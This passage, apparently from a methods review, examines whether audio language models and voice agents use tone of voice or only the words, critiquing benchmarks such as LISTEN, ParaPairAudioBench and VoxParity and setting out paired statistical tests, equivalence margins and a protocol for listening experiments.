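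With two options, accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the "both right" and "both wrong" shares. A model that ignores the voice can therefore have the same accuracy as one that often misreads it. An experimenter also needs the rate at which answers change with the voice, though that rate can be equally high whether the model uses the voice well or badly.

In *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), editing two properties of the sound raised the rate at which models mistook sincere speech for sarcasm to 34–61% in English and 19–41% in Chinese. The voice clearly affected the models' answers, but it made them less accurate.

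Two recordings of a sentence also differ unintentionally, for example in background noise or length, and some models vary their answers even when given the same recording twice. A second take in the same tone shows how much a model's answers change when the emotion doesn't. Another option is to edit a single recording. *CLASH* (2026), a test of sarcasm detectors, set the pitch of each English utterance to its median and evened out the loudness, but kept the timing. For Mandarin, it only halved the variation in pitch, because pitch distinguishes words in that language. A detector that still works on such recordings may be using the rhythm, so its success doesn't prove that it relies on the words.

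### One sentence in seven styles

In their study of seven speaking styles, Koduru and colleagues also compared how strongly the words and the style influenced the models' descriptions of tone. They sorted the descriptions by keyword into categories such as "angry" or "whispering", then used normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other:

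leakage ratio = NMI(category, words) / [NMI(category, words) + NMI(category, style)]

A ratio near 1 means the category depends mostly on the words. The table includes Chroma-4B, a spoken dialogue model that can clone voices.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Chroma-4B | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI with the words | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.140 |
| NMI with the style | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.374 |
| Leakage ratio | 97.7% | 84.4% | 27.2% |
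| Leakage ratio, sentences in seven groups | 78.7% | 31.8% | 2.0% |
| Sentences with the same category in all seven styles | 30.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% |

The 97.7% for Qwen2-Audio comes from comparing two measures of association, and is not the share of its answers that the words determined. The comparison is also biased. There are only seven styles but many sentences, each with few recordings, so even random answers would seem to depend somewhat on the sentence. Koduru and colleagues therefore sorted the sentences into seven groups by vocabulary and recalculated the ratio.

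The order of the models stays the same, but Chroma moves from mostly words to mostly style. Whether it is "content-driven" therefore depends on which version one trusts. The correction may go too far, because sentences with similar vocabulary can express different emotions. Shuffling the answers among the recordings and measuring the remaining NMI would estimate the bias more directly.

The result for Qwen2-Audio holds either way, because the style had almost no association with its answers. Yet the model gave at least two different categories to about 70% of the sentences. Most of those changes must have come from something other than the style, such as the speaker or the particular take. Counting changed answers without checking whether they followed the style would have greatly overstated the model's sensitivity to tone.

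Chroma described "Go to hell!" as "angry" in all seven styles, even when the speaker whispered or laughed. Qwen2.5-Omni recognised the sad and whispered versions but described both the confused and laughing versions as "disgusted". Across all sentences, Qwen2.5-Omni was sensitive to delivery, but its accuracy was high only when the sound was unmistakable. It was right on 94% of the whispers and 85% of the laughing recordings, but only 30% of the sad ones and 4% of the confused ones.

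### Neutral, matching and conflicting words

LISTEN, the benchmark in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, varies the words as well as the voice. One set has neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" spoken in different emotional tones. In a second set, the words match the emotion of the voice. A third set has sarcastic television clips, in which the words and voice conflict. For each set, the models receive the transcript, the recording or both. The table gives accuracy in percent and omits the transcript-only scores for neutral and conflicting words, because the correct answer in those tests is the emotion of the words, not of the voice.

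| Model | Neutral: audio | Neutral: both | Matching: text | Matching: audio | Matching: both | Conflicting: audio | Conflicting: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9 | 41.7 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 24.6 | 36.6 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 35.8 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 29.3 | 25.3 | 38.7 | 42.4 | 43.1 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 34.0 | 19.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
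| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Always the commonest emotion | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The study concludes that the models rely mainly on the words, which it calls lexical dominance. The best evidence is that four of the five models score lower in the second column than in the first, with Qwen2.5-Omni dropping 14 points. The transcript contains nothing that isn't already in the recording, so adding it shouldn't have lowered the score of a model that weighed the voice properly.

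Other results are weaker evidence than they appear. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the neutral transcripts alone, but the right answer to all of them is "neutral", so a model that always answered "neutral" would have scored 100%. The models also often answered "neutral" when they heard only laughs, sighs and similar sounds. Those clips had no words to follow, so the answer looks more like a default, which could also explain some of the "neutral" answers to spoken sentences.

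On conflicting words, only three of the ten scores beat a constant guess of the commonest emotion. LISTEN also has a baseline for each model's own answering habits:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in which the model names emotion i, and qᵢ is the share of items for which that emotion is correct. In an invented test where 40% of speakers express ridicule, a model that answers "ridicule" 80% of the time gets 32% of items right from this tendency alone. With both inputs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6% against a baseline of 23.3%, while Baichuan-Omni-1.5 scored 36.0% against 32.0%, so Baichuan showed little sign of telling the emotions apart.

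Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly named happiness, surprise, sadness or no emotion when given the transcripts, but mostly ridicule and frustration when given the recordings. The study interprets this as evidence that models detect the conflict between words and voice but can't identify the specific emotion. However, television clips can contain audience laughter, which would suggest ridicule without any analysis of the speaker's tone. The three sets also come from different collections with different numbers of answer options, so differences between them may not be due to how the words and voice relate.

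*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* reports a similar test in which models followed the text in 78% of conflicts on average. It also explains why an experimenter should check whether a model can identify emotion from audio alone. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 did so only 9.9% of the time, below the 12.5% expected by chance. If it follows the words in a conflict, that doesn't show whether it relies more on text or audio, because it couldn't recognize the emotion in the voice.

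The answer format also affects the results. When the experimenters prevented Qwen2-Audio from using the conflicting text in its middle layers as it generated words, the share of free-form answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%. They found no such effect with multiple-choice questions, so a benchmark that uses only those could miss an effective fix.

### Do different words distract a judge?

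In *ParaPairAudioBench*, a judge hears two recordings and decides which better fits an instruction, such as to whisper, or declares a tie. Some pairs have the same transcript and others don't. Accuracy on speaking style, in percent, seems to show that models depend heavily on the words:

| Judge | Same transcript | Different transcripts | Ties | Pairs with a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
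| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.8 | 36.6 | 18.0 | 79.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 83.6 | 33.2 | 10.7 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 66.2 | 26.4 | 3.8 | 69.0 |
| SpeechJudge | 65.6 | 21.5 | 1.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 44.6 | 32.9 | 17.6 | 54.0 |

The study attributes the drop in the second column to reliance on text, but the last two columns suggest another cause. Models rarely declare a tie, and the ties seem concentrated among the pairs with different transcripts. SpeechJudge got 65.6% of the same-transcript pairs right but only 1.7% of the ties, so few same-transcript pairs can be ties. The human scores also support this, because the score for same-transcript pairs equals the score for pairs with a winner, and the score for different-transcript pairs equals the score for ties.

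The overall scores imply that a quarter of the style pairs share a transcript. If none of these is a tie, one can calculate each model's accuracy on the different-transcript pairs that have a winner. Gemini 2.5 Flash would score 74.2%, which is about ten points below its same-transcript score instead of 47 points below. GPT-4o Audio would score 71.8%, which is higher than its same-transcript score. Most of the apparent effect of the words would then come from the models' tendency not to declare ties. People can recognise ties, which would explain why their scores hardly change.

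The pattern reverses on emphasis, where the judge decides which recording stresses a given word. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 43.5% with the same transcript and 56.4% with different ones, and GPT-4o Audio scored 34.9% and 53.4%. The study suggests that differences in the rhythm and intonation of whole sentences make emphasis easier to hear. If so, same-transcript pairs are the better test of whether a model can hear stress on a single word.

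### Naming distress and acting on it

In the tests so far, models had to name or compare properties of a voice. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) instead examined the decisions made by four production systems that converse in speech: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash. Each system took three kinds of call, five times per delivery.

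| Call | The caller's words | Delivery | What the agent should do | Runs that followed the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency dispatcher returns a dropped call | Everything is fine | crying | send help to check on the caller | 20 of 20 |
| A bank confirms a transfer of $8,400 | The transfer is authorised | frightened | escalate | 19 of 20 |
| A recruiter seeks volunteers for a food drive | "Sign me up" | sarcastic | not enrol the caller | 20 of 20 |

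In the control calls, where the caller sounded calm or sincere, the systems made the same decisions.

The experimenters then played the callers' opening words to the systems and asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four systems answered yes much more often for the emotional recording than for the control, and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus told the two apart in every run. A text model given only the words answered yes in none of 20 runs for distress and fear and in 5 of 20 for sarcasm. The three systems could therefore detect the emotional tone in the audio, although they had failed to act on it.

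The delivery strongly affected Qwen3.5 Omni Flash's answers, but in the wrong direction. It called the sincere recording sarcastic in all 20 runs and the sarcastic one in only 4.

Prompts helped in only one scenario. When the prompt told the systems not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the caller sounded under pressure, they escalated the frightened call in 15 of 20 runs and still approved most of the calm ones. With a milder instruction to pay attention to how the caller sounds, GPT Realtime 2 escalated the frightened call in three runs of five, but it did the same with the calm call, so the prompt had made it more cautious in general. The calm recording is necessary to distinguish this general caution from a response to the caller's voice.

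The systems' failure to act may partly reflect their instructions. The dispatcher's prompt described the conversation as "a short, routine callback", and the bank's prompt stated that asking the customer was the only way to verify the transfer. The instructions don't explain the third scenario, where the recruiter's prompt included listening for whether the agreement matched the caller's "actual willingness", yet the systems still enrolled every sarcastic caller. Mangla points out that the experiment is also small, with only three scenarios, and didn't test people on the same decisions. Only the caller's opening words were identical in the two deliveries, because a language model wrote the later lines during the call.

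Mangla's VoxParity benchmark has 130 scenarios in which the right action differs between two deliveries of the same words. A system that reads an exact transcript can't be right on both, and the best audio system was right on both in 35% of the scenarios. Whether a system acted on a caller's emotion depended on its instructions. On emotional calls, the four leading systems gained 33 points more from the audio than the cascade did when the instructions stated the relevant rule, but had no detectable advantage when the rule was missing.

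When these systems had recognised panic, gasping or another sign of acute alarm, they still did what the words asked in 6% of cases, compared with 52% for quieter states such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm.

### Misleading text and false transcripts

*DEAF* (2026) extends conflict tests to background sounds and to the speaker's age and sex, and compares misleading spoken words with a misleading written prompt. Its seven models generally did worst when both pointed to the same wrong answer. On emotion, no model then scored above 6.6%. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on conflicting clips and "sensitivity", the share of items on which the grader's verdict (correct, misled or other) differs between the matching and the conflicting clip. Taken literally, this formula gives a score of zero to a model that always answers correctly, because its verdict never changes. A model that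 always follows the text also scores zero, because it is wrong on every conflicting clip, so only the separate accuracy figures could distinguish the two. A model that is right on every matching clip and on a share p of the conflicting ones would score 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%, and the highest reported score for any condition is 49.9%. The drop when both the speech and the prompt are misleading probably reflects lower accuracy, since false hints are unlikely to make a model perfect.

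Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, tested conflicts between spoken and written words rather than between words and tone. Each model received a spoken sentence and a transcript with one detail changed, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The prompt warned that the transcript might be wrong and asked for an answer based on the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the false transcript 16.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.2%. As a control, Billa replaced the audio with Whisper's transcript and kept the same kind of warning. Gemini then followed the false transcript 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%. The control covers only the 93% of items where Whisper got the crucial word right, but this can't explain the gap, because even if Gemini had followed the false transcript on every excluded item in the audio test, it would still have done so on about 10% of the others. The models could evidently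 follow the instruction, but did so less reliably when the correct words were in audio rather than text. In a test on English and Japanese, telling Gemini that the transcript was "deliberately corrupted" reduced the rate from 19.0% to 3.8%, whereas making it transcribe the audio first raised the rate to 33.0%.

### When it makes sense to follow the words

A model that follows the words in a conflict isn't necessarily deaf to the voice. Suppose there are two equally common emotions, the words indicate the right one 90% of the time, and the model's impression of the voice is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the words suggest happiness and the voice suggests anger, the odds that the speaker is happy are

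(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 3.9 to 1

or 79%. If the voice also suggests happiness, the probability is 95%. The best answer is "happy" both times. This invented model would fail every conflict in which the voice is right, and its answer would never change when the voice does, yet it takes the voice into account every time. An experimenter who records the probabilities of the answers would see the effect that the answers alone conceal.

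Conflicts may also be rare in ordinary speech. If they make up 2% of a system's calls, always following the words lowers accuracy by at most two points, and a test made entirely of conflicts greatly exaggerates the loss. But the rare calls can matter most. In VoxParity, the 28 systems carried out the routine request on 41% of the calls where the audio warranted protection, and overreacted on 12% of the ordinary ones. Volunteers making the same decisions had rates of 18% and 21%. A system that is too seldom cautious can still have excellent average accuracy if almost all of its calls are ordinary.

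Relying on the words is harder to defend as a sensible policy when the prompt tells the model to go by the voice, because a sensible policy would change with the instructions. Corrêa, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech*, found that four models judged emotion mainly by the meaning of the words. According to Bartelds and colleagues, this held even when the prompt told the models to ignore the words.

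The difficulty is not limited to specially made recordings. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, tested three models on acted, conversational and spontaneous speech. Whenever the models received audio, disagreement between words and voice raised the odds of an error, even after adjusting for the speaker's emotion. Classifiers trained on the same features showed the opposite pattern, so the information needed to resolve the disagreement was probably available and the models combined it badly.

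### Which test answers which doubt

Swapping the voice addresses three doubts about a gain from audio. The words can't cause the difference because they are the same in both recordings, and neither can hints in the question, which also stays the same. If the experimenter examines each pair, helpful and harmful effects can't cancel out unnoticed. Text-only and oracle conditions can't address these doubts because they never change the sound. A conflict test also shows how a model behaves when the words and the voice point to different answers, which scores on ordinary recordings don't show.

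A swap test can't explain why an answer stays the same. If Phi-4-multimodal gave the same answer to two stress patterns, it would seem unable to detect stress. Only its low oracle score on StressTest shows that detecting stress better might not help. Swap tests also reveal little about existing benchmarks. The transcript-only score shows how much of a benchmark's result the words can produce, whereas a swap test usually requires new recordings, as does a conflict test, according to Peng and colleagues.

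In the emergency callback, the crying and calm recordings showed that the voice made no difference to the decision, and the direct question showed that three of the systems could hear it. A further run with "the caller is crying" in the text would show whether a system still ends the call when told about the distress. If it does, the fix should target its instructions or judgment rather than its hearing. Mangla tried this kind of fix on emotional calls whose instructions left out the relevant rule. When the prompt described the caller's voice and also stated the rule, the share of calls on which gemini-3.7-flash acted correctly rose from 40% to 83%.

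## When a difference is too small or too confounded to interpret

Mangla gained 43 points by rewriting a prompt, and few effects in this field are that large. Many models score only three to five points higher when given a recording, a difference small enough to come from the choice of items, chance variation between runs or a change in the instructions.

### Comparing answers in pairs

If each condition uses different items, one set may be easier. Using the same items throughout removes this problem and lets the experimenter compare the answers item by item. In an invented example, a model answers 400 items and scores 40% with the transcript and 45% with the recording.

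| | Right with audio | Wrong with audio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with transcript | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Wrong with transcript | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

McNemar's test looks only at the 80 items where the results differ. If audio made no difference on average, each of these would be as likely to favour the transcript as the recording, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

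z = (50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) = 2.24

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time (p = 0.025). The exact version of the test, which uses coin-toss probabilities directly, gives 0.034. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version. This subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided value, which gives 0.026 here. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate never exceeded the permitted 5% in the 9,595 scenarios they examined.

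The gain also needs a confidence interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference:

SE(A − T) = √(SE_A² + SE_T² − 2r × SE_A × SE_T)

Here A and T are the audio and transcript-only scores, and r is the correlation between the two sets of results across items. Each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points and r is 0.59, so the 5-point gain has a standard error of 2.2 and a 95% interval of 0.6 to 9.4. If the two scores were treated as independent, the interval would be −1.8 to 11.8.

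The p-value and interval depend on how many answers audio corrected and how many it spoiled, not only on the two scores. If audio had corrected 100 answers and spoiled 80, the scores would still be 45% and 40%, but p would be 0.14 and the interval −1.6 to 11.6 points. Publishing all four counts lets readers check both.

To estimate the interval with a paired bootstrap, the experimenter draws 400 items at random from the original 400, with repeats allowed, keeps each item's two results together and recalculates the gain. This is repeated thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. The method also works for scores other than right or wrong, but *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, points out that it overstates certainty when few results differ. If audio corrects five of 400 answers and makes none wrong, the bootstrap gives p = 0.013, compared with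 0.031 for the mid-p test and 0.063 for the exact test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs both McNemar's test and a bootstrap.

These calculations assume that the items are independent, which is doubtful if many come from the same speaker or call. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. With speech, the experimenter can resample whole speakers or calls instead of individual items.

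Testing many models also makes a false positive more likely. If 11 models gain nothing from audio and their tests are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one gain or loss will look significant at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, therefore calls for a correction for multiple comparisons as well as pairing.

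### Recovery between two close references

Suppose the oracle score O in the first example is 50%. Recovery, the gain from audio as a share of the distance between the two text scores, is then 5/10, or 50%. That sounds informative, but both numbers in the fraction are uncertain. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, describes Fieller's method for finding an interval. It keeps every possible recovery ρ for which

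|(A − T) − ρ(O − T)| ≤ 1.96 × the standard error of (A − T) − ρ(O − T)

The table applies this to two invented models with 400 items per condition.

| T | A | O | Recovery | 95% interval, same items | 95% interval, different items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 50 | 50% | 8% to 92% | −31% to 133% |
| 40 | 65 | 90 | 50% | 40% to 60% | 39% to 61% |

The same-item intervals assume that each pair of conditions disagrees on 80 items in the first row and on 140 to 220 in the second. The first model's references are 10 points apart, so it may have recovered almost none or almost all of the gap between them. The same recovery is a useful estimate when the references are 50 points apart.

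If the first model's oracle score were 44%, its recovery would be 125%, and O − T would no longer be clearly different from zero. Fieller's method would then give no finite limits for recovery. Franz warns that an ordinary bootstrap of the ratio can be badly wrong in such cases, because it always gives finite limits. Averaging recovery over several models is also risky, because one model with nearly equal references can dominate the average. It is safer to report A − T and O − T with their intervals, and to state where recovery has no finite interval.

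### No significant gain is not the same as no gain

The version of the example with p = 0.14 doesn't show that audio made no difference, since its interval includes gains of up to 11.6 points. To show that a gain is negligible, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains these tests for a general scientific audience. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and uses two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out both a gain and a loss larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

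Suppose the equivalence margin is three points either way, and adding audio corrects 42 of 400 answers and makes 38 wrong. The gain is one point, with a 90% interval of −2.7 to 4.7. The interval extends past the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With four times as many items and the same proportions, the interval shrinks to −0.8 to 2.8, which is within the margin, and the experimenter can call the two scores equivalent. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), a study of text models, applies the same rule and labels an interval of −6.1 to 3.6 points inconclusive.

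The equivalence margin should reflect a practical decision, such as the smallest gain that would justify replacing a cascade with an audio model. Researchers must fix it before they see the results, because afterward they can choose a margin wide enough to contain them. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) recommends publishing the interval along with the margin, which lets readers apply a stricter margin. Even a successful equivalence test covers only the average, in which gains and losses can cancel out.

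### Frustrated patients on the phone

In *Does the Voice Matter?*, Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) took 150 patient turns from six real follow-up calls that an automated voice agent made to eye patients. Half of these turns were frustrated, according to three annotators. The researchers added 150 turns of similar length from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni classified each turn as frustrated or not, once from the recording and once from the transcript. Each answer was the majority of three runs. The table covers the clinical turns, with mid-p values calculated from the published counts.

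| Model | Only audio right | Only transcript right | Gain from audio, in points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 10 | 4.7 (−2.0 to 11.3) | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 20 | 3.3 (−5.3 to 12.0) | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 19 | 38 | −12.7 (−22.0 to −3.3) | 0.01 |

Neither Gemini model's gain is clearly above zero. Pooling the two models and both sets of turns gives a gain of 4.9 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 9.1. But half of those turns come from actors, and on the clinical calls alone the pooled gain is 4.0 points (−2.3 to 10.3). Adding Qwen2.5-Omni reduces the gain over both sets to 0.7 points. The pooled gain therefore depends heavily on which models and recordings are included, and it doesn't describe any individual model.

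In about 2,000 calls, 59% of patients' turns had only one or two words, compared with 13% in the acted collection. Each model recognised only two of the 21 frustrated one-word turns from the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 13 (62%) from the recordings, but 12 of the 21 turns came from a single call, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. When Michael and colleagues resampled whole calls, the interval for that rate ran from 0% to 85%.

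A later extension of the study covered 714 turns from 30 calls. The two Gemini 2.5 models together gained 3.0 points from audio (−1.0 to 7.5), while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3.5 points (−6.0 to 0.0). A developer can't assume that a new version will use the voice as well as the old one. A classifier given only the number of words in each turn reached 57.3%, so an audio score should beat this baseline as well as chance.

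### When the instructions change with the input

The audio prompt in this study told the models to explain their answers from the tone, pacing, pauses and pitch, "not the words alone". The transcript prompt told them to judge by the words alone. The gain could come from the recording, the instruction or both.

Michael and colleagues repeated the test with one prompt for both inputs, which asked for the patient's emotional state without mentioning words or voice. On the six clinical calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash now scored 1.3 points lower with audio (−7.7 to 4.7), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.7 points higher (−7.0 to 6.8). They conclude that the gain disappears, but the intervals include gains of about five and seven points, so the rerun doesn't show that the two inputs give equivalent scores.

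The one-word turns are better evidence that the instruction matters. Across the 30 calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns (59%) from audio when told to listen for delivery, but only four with the neutral prompt. The listening prompt also led it to flag 77 of the 278 one-word turns that weren't frustrated (28%), so it could partly tell the two groups apart but raised many false alarms.

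The right comparison depends on the question. A developer choosing between two complete systems should give each its best prompt, but an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the recording needs the same prompt for both inputs. To test the effect of the voice under a listening prompt, the experimenter could use that prompt with both the original recording and a synthetic reading of the transcript.

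Small changes in wording and random variation between runs also affect scores. Qwen2.5-Omni's three runs on the clinical recordings differed by up to 8.7 points. Researchers can address this by using several paraphrases and repeating each one, with the same set in every condition. In an example where the questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the score. He advises against lowering the model's randomness just to make the results look steadier, because this can change the score itself.

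### An emotion score with nothing to compare it to

In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) had people rate the replies of 15 spoken-dialogue systems to emotionally ambiguous callers. A modular pipeline scored highest on "Emotion Understanding", at 3.36. In this pipeline, GPT-4o writes the reply after another component has processed the speech, typically by transcribing it. GPT-Realtime-2, which receives the audio directly, scored 3.34. If GPT-4o received only the words, the pipeline scored highest without using tone of voice, and GPT-Realtime-2 could have earned its score from the words too. Ayllon and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't establish an advantage from audio.

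In a separate test, the team compared recordings with transcripts. On nine naturalistic scenarios, four systems did better with audio, ten did worse and one scored the same. On ten scripted scenarios, ten systems did better with audio and five did worse. Nine systems gained from audio on one set and lost on the other. If each gain or loss were a coin toss, about seven of the 15 systems would do this, so chance is hard to rule out. GPT-Realtime-2 gained 0.17 points on both sets, but a quarter of systems would gain on both by chance. More scenarios and paired tests, which the team lists as future work, could show whether its gain is real.

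### Familiar recordings and unreliable scorers

A model may have seen the test recordings during training. Ayllon and colleagues looked for signs of this in 11 speech recognisers. They silenced names and numbers in public test recordings and checked whether the recognisers transcribed them anyway. They also checked whether the recognisers reproduced mistakes in the official transcripts. Most of the 11 showed signs of fitting the test sets on at least one of four such checks. These signs largely disappeared when a generic synthetic voice spoke the same content.

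An audio language model with this kind of familiarity could name the emotion by recognising the clip, and its gain from audio would look like use of the voice. Even a voice-swap test would miss the problem if it used recordings from the training data. The simplest remedy is to leave out known overlaps with the training data, as Peng and Nuchged did. If the developer has not disclosed the training data, new speakers can record the same sentences. A gain that shrinks sharply on the new recordings would be a warning sign that the model recognised the originals.

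In speaking tasks, the automatic scorer can also distort a difference. If the whisper detector that Kim and colleagues use flags 90.8% of whispers and 0.2% of normal utterances in the models' speech, as it did in human recordings, then

true share of whispers = (measured share − 0.002) / (0.908 − 0.002)

and a measured 50% means that the model really whispered about 55% of the time. A scorer with constant error rates makes the differences between conditions look smaller. A scorer whose errors vary from one condition to another can create a difference where none exists, for example if the speech sounds more robotic in one of them. The remedy is to have people label a random sample from every condition and estimate the error rates separately.

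Experimenters who use a language model as a judge should also validate it on clips whose words give no hint of the target emotion. Ayllon and colleagues found that such judges' ratings of vocal expression had an average correlation of 0.47 with human ratings, but only 0.25 without the tests in which the text made the target emotion obvious. For some properties, a specialised classifier is the better choice. When deciding whether two clips had the same speaker, the best specialised classifier was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for the best general audio model.

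### A short protocol for listening tests

Run these conditions on every item:

- the question and options without audio or transcript
- the transcript
- the original recording
- the transcript with the target value stated
- a neutral synthetic reading of the transcript
- where possible, a second recording with the same words and a different delivery

Keep these the same in every condition:

- the items, answer options and order of the options
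- the question, in several paraphrases, with any listening instruction tested separately
- the model version, sampling settings and number of repeats
- the treatment of punctuation, refusals and unusable answers

Before seeing any results, choose the equivalence margin and decide which models and recordings to pool. Then report:

- the number of items, speakers and calls, and any known overlap with training data
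- every model's score in every condition, before any pooling
- the four counts of items right or wrong with the transcript and with audio
- A − T with its 95% interval, and its 90% interval next to the margin
- O − T with its interval, and recovery with a Fieller interval
- the scorer's error rates in each condition, if software or another model graded the answers
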